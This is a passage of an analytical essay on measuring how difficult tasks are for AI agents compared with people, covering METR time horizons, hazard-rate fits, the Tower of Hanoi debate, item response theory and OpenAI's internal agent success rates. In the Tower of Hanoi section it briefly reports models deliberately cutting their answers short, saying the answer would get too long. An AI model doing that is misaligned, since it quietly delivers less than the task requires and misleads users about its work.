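The results for people depart from the formula even more. METR's baseliners had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard implies a 25% success rate at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for twelve hours, which is the figure for six.) Their actual success rate at twelve hours was above 20%. People may be better than machines at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord also mentions a more mundane explanation, that the baseliners differ in ability and the stronger ones still succeed at lengths where nearly all the weaker ones have failed.

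### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. His post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* adopts a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which another researcher had fitted to METR's data. It has one extra number, which we can call a:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^a)

If a is 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. If a is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The fitted value was below 1 for every model and usually near 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. With a 50% horizon of four hours, these values give:

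| | a = 1 | a = 0.6 (AI agents) | a = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Chance of success at 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

The last figure is absurd, since nobody completes a task in a sixth of a second. The curves were fitted to much longer tasks and can't be trusted for such short ones. Ord makes a similar point about agents. METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data almost equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long.

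Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling curve doesn't show a falling hazard. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task, equally common at every length, with a constant hazard on both but a half-life of one hour on the first kind and 16 hours on the second. Its average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks and 45% on four-hour tasks. If we took the 73% and assumed a constant hazard, we would expect only 28% at four hours (0.73^4). The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant on every task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the second kind.

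Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, passing the same one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, even when some kinds of task are harder than others. In the example above, both chances are 58%. Two passes at one hour should be less likely than one pass at two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and more likely if it rises.

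Zhao applied this test to the tens of thousands of runs that METR has published and found no evidence that the hazard falls for any model. In METR's first data release, the hazard appeared to rise for the five strongest models. In the second, it appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

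The test assumes that a two-hour task is just a longer version of a one-hour task, but METR's data can't confirm this. The results could equally mean that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time it takes people. To tell which is true, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a deliberately dull task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, only accurate lookup and addition. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant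 99% accuracy per step, half of the runs would have contained a mistake only after 69 turns.

The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues investigated why by editing the record of earlier turns. With a perfect record, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the record. The models seem to have continued the pattern in the record, including its mistakes, and larger models were just as prone to this. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

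Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn before its success rate fell to 50%, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. If accuracy per step is constant, these figures correspond to one error in about 3,000 steps and one in about 620. A gain of roughly a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy per step therefore made the number of steps nearly five times as large.

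This is the best-supported cause here, since the experimenters controlled both the length of the task and the errors in it. But the evidence mostly shows what happens when a model has to do everything in text. An agent that can write a short program would add up the numbers without a mistake.

### A thousand moves in a simple puzzle

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to study how models perform as problems become more complex. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

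The models did well with few disks and then suffered what Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but from eight disks on, almost all the solutions in its reasoning were wrong. Giving the models the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less instead of more. The researchers concluded that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

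Part of the collapse occurs because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate makes the success rate fall steeply. But this can't explain all of it. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time gets about 99.9% of its moves right, and at that rate it would solve the eight-disk puzzle 78% of the time.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributes the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to the test. Each written move takes about ten tokens, so a 13-disk solution would need about 82,000, but the models could write at most 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that this limit doesn't explain failures at eight or nine disks, which need no more than about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short on purpose, and cites outputs in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the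 answer from getting too long.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. There were too few trials for a firm result, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have been recalling it. Still, the test shows that a model can fail to list the moves and yet write a correct program that generates them.

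The second, more damaging complaint concerned another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people, with six or more pairs in some puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that with a boat of that size the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore given models a score of zero on puzzles that have no solution. For this reason, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a later study of the same question, used only the Tower of Hanoi.

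The impossible cases don't explain every failure either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, but made about 100 correct moves in a row in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Both sides of the dispute accept that the number of moves can't explain this, but they give different reasons.

Lawsen points to the choices a player faces. In the Tower of Hanoi, every second move shifts the smallest disk in a fixed direction, and in between only one legal move leaves that disk in place. A person who knows this can solve the ten-disk puzzle at one move a second in 17 minutes, and the 15-disk puzzle in about nine hours, without having to think. In Wood's terms, the longer puzzle has no more component complexity than the shorter one, because it involves no new kinds of act. River Crossing, by contrast, requires the player to look ahead.

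Shojaee and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the search for an 11-move solution is still tiny compared with the search for a 255-move one. They suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. McCoy and colleagues tested the same cause with ciphers, but here it is only a guess. Shojaee and colleagues also concede that one can't tell which problem is easier for a model from computational complexity alone, without knowing the training data, so they compare difficulty within each puzzle, not between puzzles.

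### Long for people, short for machines

Some tasks take people a long time for reasons that hardly affect a machine, such as the amount of text to read. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to find every clause about late payment in 300 contracts. Even if each clause is easy to recognise, the lawyer spends nearly all of that time reading. A language model can read the same contracts in minutes.

Breadth of knowledge has a similar effect. Medical students study for years before taking the licensing exam, but even the weakest model in the comparison by Li and colleagues answered most of the exam's questions correctly. A question that combines two specialties is hard for a person who has trained in only one of them, but may be no harder than any other for a model that has read about both. A commenter on the essay about horizons argues that working memory limits a lot of human thinking, so tests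 that strain it distinguish well between people, but we may learn little from them about a machine that can keep a whole book available at once.

Parallel copies shorten a task further if its parts don't depend on one another. If six hours of an eight-hour job consist of checking separate files, one hundred copies of an agent working at human speed could finish the checking in under four minutes, but no number of copies would shorten the other two hours. Parallel work therefore helps most with tasks that have many acts and little coordinative complexity, which can be the longest tasks for a person working alone.

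Copies of a model can also try the same problem in different ways. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). This works only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, so it favours the same checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning. The attempts must also fail for different reasons, but GPT-5's consistent failures on some of METR's tasks suggest that copies of one model often fail for the same reasons.

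## Can one scale of difficulty serve both people and machines?

A task that takes a person hours may take a machine minutes, and sometimes the reverse is true. A scale that served both would give each task one number that predicts how often people fail at it and how often machines do. Researchers have tried to get such a number from test results, ratings of what a task demands, its cost in dollars and the computing power it needs.

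### Converting test results into hours

METR starts from human time and checks how well it predicts a machine's success. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the opposite direction. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models passed and failed it, and only then compared it with how long people take. Their version of item response theory gives each task two numbers instead of one:

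probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2.

The results came from METR's first suite of 170 tasks and four other tests: SWE-bench Verified, a set of machine-learning competitions, the Cybench hacking contests, and a collection of professional work from 44 occupations. Liu and colleagues plotted the difficulty of METR's tasks against the logarithm of human time, and a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. A task two units harder than a 30-minute task should therefore take a person about two and a half hours, even if nobody has timed a person doing it.

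They checked such predictions on Cybench, where the organisers had recorded how long the first human solver took. About 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. This figure overstates their accuracy, because the top of that range is four times the bottom and the estimates accounted for only 45% of the variation. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates matched the annotators' time bands better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did.

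Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. When every model fails a task, we can't tell from the results whether its difficulty is just above the best model's ability or far above it. The method therefore works worst on the tasks hardest for machines, which are often the ones whose difficulty a forecaster most wants to know.

The best models in the BRIDGE data had a 50% horizon of about two hours, while METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Their estimates of the pace of progress are closer, with the horizon doubling about every six months in BRIDGE and every seven in METR's first paper. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours.

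### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for machines. METR's own curve is based on the same assumption, although METR (2026) wrote in January that a more flexible curve would be better.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian fitted one in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend wherever the data bend:

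log-odds of success = ability − β × f(logarithm of human time)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for a machine, and it is the same for all 26 systems. It is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a three-minute one.

To see what this does to the time horizon, suppose that three-minute tasks have a difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks 0.5 and five-hour tasks 3. These numbers are invented, but they have the shape that Nguyen and Fithian found. Three systems with abilities of 0, 0.5 and 3 would have these success rates:

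| 50% time horizon | Ability | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 50% | 38% | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 8% |
| 5 hours | 3 | 95% | 92% | 50% |

The second system's horizon is ten times as long as the first's, but its success rates are at most 12 points higher. The third system's horizon is ten times as long as the second's, and its success rates are 33 to 42 points higher. The two jumps look the same size on METR's chart.

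Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. The curves were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest recent systems, the straight line and the spline gave almost the same horizons, so the flat stretch affects how we interpret progress in 2023 and 2024 more than in 2026.

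### Do the two findings conflict?

BRIDGE's evidence for a straight line doesn't rule out the bend in the spline. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, and the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes covers about four of them. If difficulty didn't rise at all in that stretch but rose steadily everywhere else, and the tasks were spread evenly over the range, a straight line would still account for about 95% of the variation. So BRIDGE's fit of 81% is compatible with a flat stretch in the middle.

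Nguyen and Fithian also think the straight line is roughly right for the suite as a whole. When they stretched and shifted their ability estimates to match METR's scale, they were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. They conclude that METR's chart may show ability, as defined in item response theory, more accurately than it shows time.

The findings do conflict about the middle of the range. In BRIDGE, going from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to five hours each takes about 2.8 units of ability. In the re-analysis, the first step is much smaller. This matters for anyone who uses BRIDGE to estimate human times, because where difficulty barely changes with time, it is very hard to infer the time from the difficulty. In the invented example, a task with an estimated difficulty of 0.25, give or take 0.25, could take a person anywhere from 3 to 30 minutes. One boundary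 between SWE-bench Verified's time bands, 15 minutes, is in the middle of this stretch.

Nobody knows whether the line continues beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. If the line were flat between one week and one month, a slight improvement could quadruple a system's horizon, whereas if it were steep, even a large improvement might extend the horizon only a little.

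Even a correct curve would describe only the average task of each length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post from February 2026, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, 27% on an unusually hard one and 98% on an unusually easy one. The average of the three is 68%. The effect is real, but METR's curve already reflects most of it, because METR fits the curve to all the tasks of a given length, including the hard ones.

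Some systems also do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks. If human time determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Adding a latent difficulty for each task explains part of the gap, but Nguyen and Fithian still needed another parameter for these differences between systems.

### Difficult for which test-takers?

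Latent difficulty is estimated from the answers of a particular group of test-takers, and it may not hold for another group. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of thousands of language models on six sets of test questions. The accuracy of newer models that had not been in the data fell steadily from the tenth of questions rated easiest to the tenth rated hardest, so language models do seem to share a scale of difficulty.

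The same difficulties had little to do with the usual signs that a question is hard for people, such as school grade, the length of the answer or the number of reasoning steps. The rank correlation between difficulty and the number of steps was 0.49 in one set of maths word problems and −0.08 in a set of harder maths problems. These signs are crude, though, and Kordi and colleagues didn't time or test any people. METR's human times are a better measure of what people find hard, and they agree much more closely with the models' results.

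Translation offers a cleaner test, because it changes the wording of a question without changing the problem. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and estimated the difficulties separately for each language. The rank correlation between the difficulties in two languages averaged 0.50. It was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. A person fluent in both French and Telugu would presumably find the same problems hard in each.

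The discrimination values transferred even less well, with an average correlation of about 0.10. BRIDGE relies on these values, while the Rasch model does not use them. The two-number model usually fits a given set of results better, but applying its numbers to a new set is riskier.

### Rating what a task demands

Ratings avoid this dependence on who took the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) describes a set of scales called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. Raters use written rubrics to score each question from 0 to 5 on 19 demands, including several kinds of knowledge, logical reasoning and attention. A question about an obscure chemical reaction might score 4 for scientific knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle might score 0 for scientific knowledge and 4 for reasoning.

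The researchers then measure an AI system separately on each demand. For scientific knowledge, they keep only the questions where no other demand is rated higher, so that the system rarely fails for another reason. They plot its success rate against the level and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a system succeeds on 60% of level-3 questions and 35% of level-4 questions, its ability is about 3.4.

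A profile of this kind can show why a question is hard, which a latent difficulty can't. It can also help to predict failures. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) trains programs that use a question's ratings to estimate, before a model sees the question, whether the model will get it wrong.

ADeLe consists of 19 scales, which don't combine into a single measure of difficulty. If one task scores 4 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, and another scores 2 and 3, neither is harder overall until somebody decides how much each demand counts. People and machines would need different weights, since a language model has read far more chemistry than any chemist. The first version of the scales also covers only text, so they don't measure the difficulty of folding laundry or clicking through a website.

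Another group has tried to give the levels a common meaning by tying them to how many people in the world could answer. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) starts from the success rates of the people who took each test and uses a language model to help estimate the rate for the whole world population. The levels then follow roughly this rule, where p is the share of people who would succeed and B is a chosen base:

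level = log_B(√B / p)

With a base of 10, a question that 32% of people could answer is at level 1, one that 3.2% could answer is at level 2, and one that 0.32% could answer is at level 3. A level then measures how rare the ability is among people, whether the subject is law or physics.

The researchers describe the result as a ratio scale, on which one question can be twice as demanding as another, but the rule doesn't support this. If the base were 100 instead of 10, the questions at levels 1 and 2 would be at levels 0.75 and 1.25, and the second would no longer be twice the first. A question that everybody in the world can answer gets 0.5, so zero doesn't mean that a question demands nothing. The steps are equal only in the sense that each one divides the number of people who succeed by the same factor.

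Even so, the rule describes only people. Few people could multiply two eight-digit numbers without a mistake, so the rule would give that task a high level, but any calculator can do it.

### Pricing the work in dollars

Money has a true ratio scale, and an employer can spend it on a person or a machine. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. With a smaller budget the agent would achieve more, and with a larger one the person would.

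METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two of the most active contributors said in interviews that a 1% speed-up took them about 16 hours, including time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

This example uses METR's human cost and an invented agent:

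| Budget | Speed-up by the agent | Speed-up by people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000, but the most it saves is about $1,250. It saves that much at a budget of $1,000, where people would have needed $2,250 for the same 0.9%. Above $1,000, each additional dollar buys more when spent on people.

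The real agents started from a version of the program that people had already improved 78 times. According to an article in The Decoder about the measure, their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, because training times vary by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. People have put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

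The human cost is uncertain because it depends on two interviews, an AI model's estimates and an assumed wage. If people were twice as efficient as METR thinks, the hypothetical agent's horizon would fall from $3,000 to about $1,200. The speed-up at that point would fall much less, from 1.2% to 0.9%, because the agent makes most of its progress early.

A dollar scale also combines the difficulty of a problem with the price of working on it. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost was for computers to test the agents' ideas, and METR thinks its setup wasted some of this. A problem with cheap experiments would look easier, even if finding good ideas took just as much thought. An agent will also have a shorter horizon on a problem if other agents have already found the improvements that agents are good at finding.

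An expenditure horizon exists only if the two curves cross, and on some problems they no longer do. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on machine-learning research, counting the experts' time at $119 an hour. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 got better results than the experts for less money at every observed budget, so it had no horizon on those tasks.

In such cases, a companion note by METR (2026) suggests picking a fixed result and dividing what a person spends to reach it by what the agent spends. If a person needs $2,500 and the agent $200, the ratio is 12.5. This works even when the agent always wins, but the ratio may be different for another result, and there is no ratio for a result that one of the two can't reach.

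Ord notes that an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task if a software engineer does it. But for the agents he looked at, horizons rose with spending at first and then levelled off. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost. If that is the price of one attempt, a success costs about 6% of the human cost, because half the attempts fail.

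Together, these results suggest that price rises fairly smoothly with difficulty for people, but for machines it mostly separates the tasks they can do from those they can't. A task the agent can do costs a few per cent of a human salary, but if it can't do the task, a bigger budget may not help. Price could become a more gradual measure for machines, since METR reports that some agents now keep improving at much higher levels of spending.

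### Ordering tasks by computing power

Economists who model the future of wages need a scale that covers every task in the economy, including those that no machine can do yet. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh use computing power as that scale. They imagine all work split into very small tasks and order these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines take over the least demanding tasks first and move up the order as computing gets cheaper.

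What happens to wages depends on a race between automation and investment in machines. Here is a simplified version, in which s is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest:

output = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

The wage is the extra output from a little more labour, which works out as output² × (1 − s)²/L². With one unit of labour and four of machinery, automation has this effect:

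| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 |

At first automation raises the wage, because machines take over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the others. Later too many workers crowd into too few tasks, and the wage falls until a worker earns no more than a machine would cost for the same job. More machinery can offset this. With 20 units of machinery instead of four, the wage at 70% automation would be 6.87.

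The long-run result therefore depends on whether task difficulty has an upper limit. If the most demanding task needs a finite amount of computation, growing computing power will eventually be enough for it. Machines can then do every task, and no amount of investment keeps wages above the cost of the equivalent machine. If there is no upper limit, people always have some tasks left, but wages keep rising only if enough tasks remain.

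The number of tasks left for people depends on how quickly tasks become rarer as the computation they need increases. Suppose the share of tasks needing more than x units of computation is x^(−0.1). Each tenfold increase in computing power then leaves people with 79% of the tasks they had before, and investment has a good chance of keeping up with automation. If the share is x^(−1), each tenfold increase leaves them with only 10%.

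Nobody has measured this for the economy. The closest evidence is about human time, not computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast tasks become rarer as they get longer, based partly on 96 METR tasks that people had been timed on. If half of the tasks longer than one hour are also longer than two, and half of those are longer than four, the share of tasks longer than x hours falls as x^(−1). But METR chose which tasks to build, and some of them have an eight-hour budget. The scarcity of long tasks in its suite reflects the cost of making tests more than the work people do.

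Computing power is also a flawed measure of difficulty because the amount a task needs depends on the method. A language model needs more than 300,000 tokens to list every move of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, but under 5,000 to write a program that generates them. We can't say how much computation a task needs until somebody has found a good method, and nobody has found one for the tasks that machines can't do. Machines may also not learn to do tasks in the order that the model assumes, since a shortage of recorded movements could keep them from folding laundry long after they have enough computing power for it.

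### Are the steps equal?

Some critics argue that none of these measures is an interval scale of what AI systems can do, so we can usually say which of two systems is better, but not how much better, or whether progress is speeding up. The sizes of the gaps come from the test and the statistics, and equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in the ability we care about. For example, halving a driver's braking time doesn't make them twice as good a driver.

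How large a gain looks on METR's horizons depends on whether we count it in minutes or in doublings. On comparable figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, this gain of 426 minutes would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. In doublings, the gain is about 1.3, compared with about 6.2 from GPT-4, at four minutes, to Opus 4.5, which seems more sensible. But we have no basis in the data for choosing doublings, and we prefer them because they fit what we already thought.

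The choice of scale affects whether progress looks exponential or steady. The time people need seems to multiply as tasks get harder for them. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its baseliners at the same tasks, but few people would call them 5 to 18 times as capable. If human time grows in this way, a system whose ability rises by the same amount every month will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and part of that growth will come from how human time increases with difficulty.

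The Rasch model, from item response theory, measures ability in equal steps, in that each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But these odds are only for the tasks in the test. The equal steps also depend on the assumption that success follows the same S-shaped curve for every task, and a different curve could fit the results about as well but space the systems differently. METR's horizons closely match the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated, but this doesn't resolve either problem, because both sets of estimates come from the same test results and the same type of curve.

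Most decisions don't need a scale with equal steps of capability. Suppose we relabel three tasks with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 4 and 9, and relabel the systems' abilities in the same way. The order of the tasks and each system's chance of success on each one stay the same, provided that we adjust the formula that relates ability and difficulty to success. A firm that wants to know how often an agent will finish its bug fixes, and at what price, gets the same answer from either set of labels. Hours and dollars also remain ratio scales for time and money. The longest horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean that the system became twice as capable.

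Korinek and Suh's model passes the same test. Wages in it depend on the share of tasks that machines can do at each date, and stretching or squeezing the scale of complexity doesn't change that share. Relabeling also doesn't remove the question of whether complexity has an upper limit. If we relabeled an endless scale to run from 0 to 1, the question would still be whether the share of automated tasks ever reaches 100%, and how fast it gets close.

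## Do difficulty measurements from tests predict success in real work?

A test can predict how often an agent will finish a firm's bug fixes only if those fixes resemble the tasks in the test. Real work usually differs in ways that make it harder for agents. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a week. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours.

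### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

METR listed five systematic differences between its first task suite and real work, and Witkin cites the list in his critique. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it can depend on value judgements. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to ration a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has a heavy penalty. Its environment changes only when the agent changes it.

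An employee who updates an online shop's prices may face all of these complications at once. She has to ask a colleague which discounts still apply, finish before the sale starts, and decide what to do about two prices that look wrong, while someone else is editing the same list. If she misplaces one decimal point, hundreds of customers may order at the wrong price before anyone notices. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

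Some differences between tests and real work make real work easier. An agent at work can ask its user a question, and the user can correct it partway through, as people do in Claude's chat service.

METR has also rated its own tasks for messiness, such as unclear instructions or feedback. Models score lower on the messier tasks but improve at a similar rate, so they reach the same level on messy tasks later. An agent whose horizon is eight times shorter on messy work is three doublings behind, or one year if horizons double every four months. The gap could be larger for ordinary work, which a program often can't score.

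### When people judge the whole result

An automatic test checks only what its author thought to check. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR's researchers reviewed the code as a maintainer would, they found none of it ready to use. It often lacked tests or documentation, or didn't meet the project's standards for code quality.

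Eighteen tasks are too few to show that the true rate was zero. If 15% of the model's solutions were usable, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 18. The model is also old, and newer ones probably write tidier code.

METR estimated that someone would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer needs for the whole task. So the agent did save time on these tasks. Its solutions were about two-thirds done, but they count as complete successes under automatic scoring and complete failures under the reviewers' scoring.

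### What agents finish inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on the research tasks its staff give to agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers January to July. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, has results up to October.

For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would take, which was also an estimate. It left out tasks with an unclear outcome, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In November it reported these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

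| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the September data, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks, and these assisted successes are not equivalent to unassisted ones.

The October rates are far below those predicted from METR's tests. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a k of 0.6, METR's curve predicts success on 83% of three-hour tasks and 76% of six-hour tasks. The 40-hour figure is a rough one from the press, and OpenAI's staff may have used several models, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap of about 40 percentage points.

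The kind of work mattered even more than its length. These rates come from OpenAI's November post and from a Russian news report about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
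| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Success rates also varied across broader categories of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October.

Monitoring may score well partly because human time is a poor measure of its difficulty. Watching a training run for three hours is a three-hour task, even if it needs only a few minutes of thought. The low success rate for code that runs finished models is more surprising, since models do so well on software tests. That code has to fit into a large private system, run quickly and use memory efficiently, and a short test task rarely has all of those requirements.

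OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One sign of such a change is that agents' output grew notably between January and August in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work they do best.

We can imagine a company whose researchers delegate only monitoring and code for running models, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring grows from 10% of requests to 50%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52%, although the agents haven't improved at either task. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, and then the overall rate would understate the agents' improvement.

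### Are horizons at work only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these company figures to argue that forecasts from tests are badly misleading. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from broken tools.

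The Google estimate uses a chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated.

For comparison, Naam estimated the same models' horizons on METR's tasks from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Among models that METR had tested, a gain of five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. His estimates were about six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

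OpenAI's published rates fit his estimate for the company fairly well. Suppose that every task in the 2–4 hour group takes 2.8 hours and every task in the 4–8 hour group takes 5.7, which are the geometric means of the limits. We can then draw a METR-style curve through the two rates for each month:

| | k | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

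The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes the adjustment and this one doesn't. The calculation also extends each curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it was drawn from.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the October curve, agents would finish about 17% of 24-hour tasks on their own. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since an intern works under direction and the definition doesn't set a success rate.

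### How much of the gap is real?

Much of Naam's gap may come from differences in the human times. METR mostly times people new to a project. OpenAI's September post doesn't specify who or what estimated its human times, or whether the imagined person already knows the code. If that person is a researcher who works on the project every day, a task rated at five hours in METR's suite might be rated at half an hour by OpenAI.

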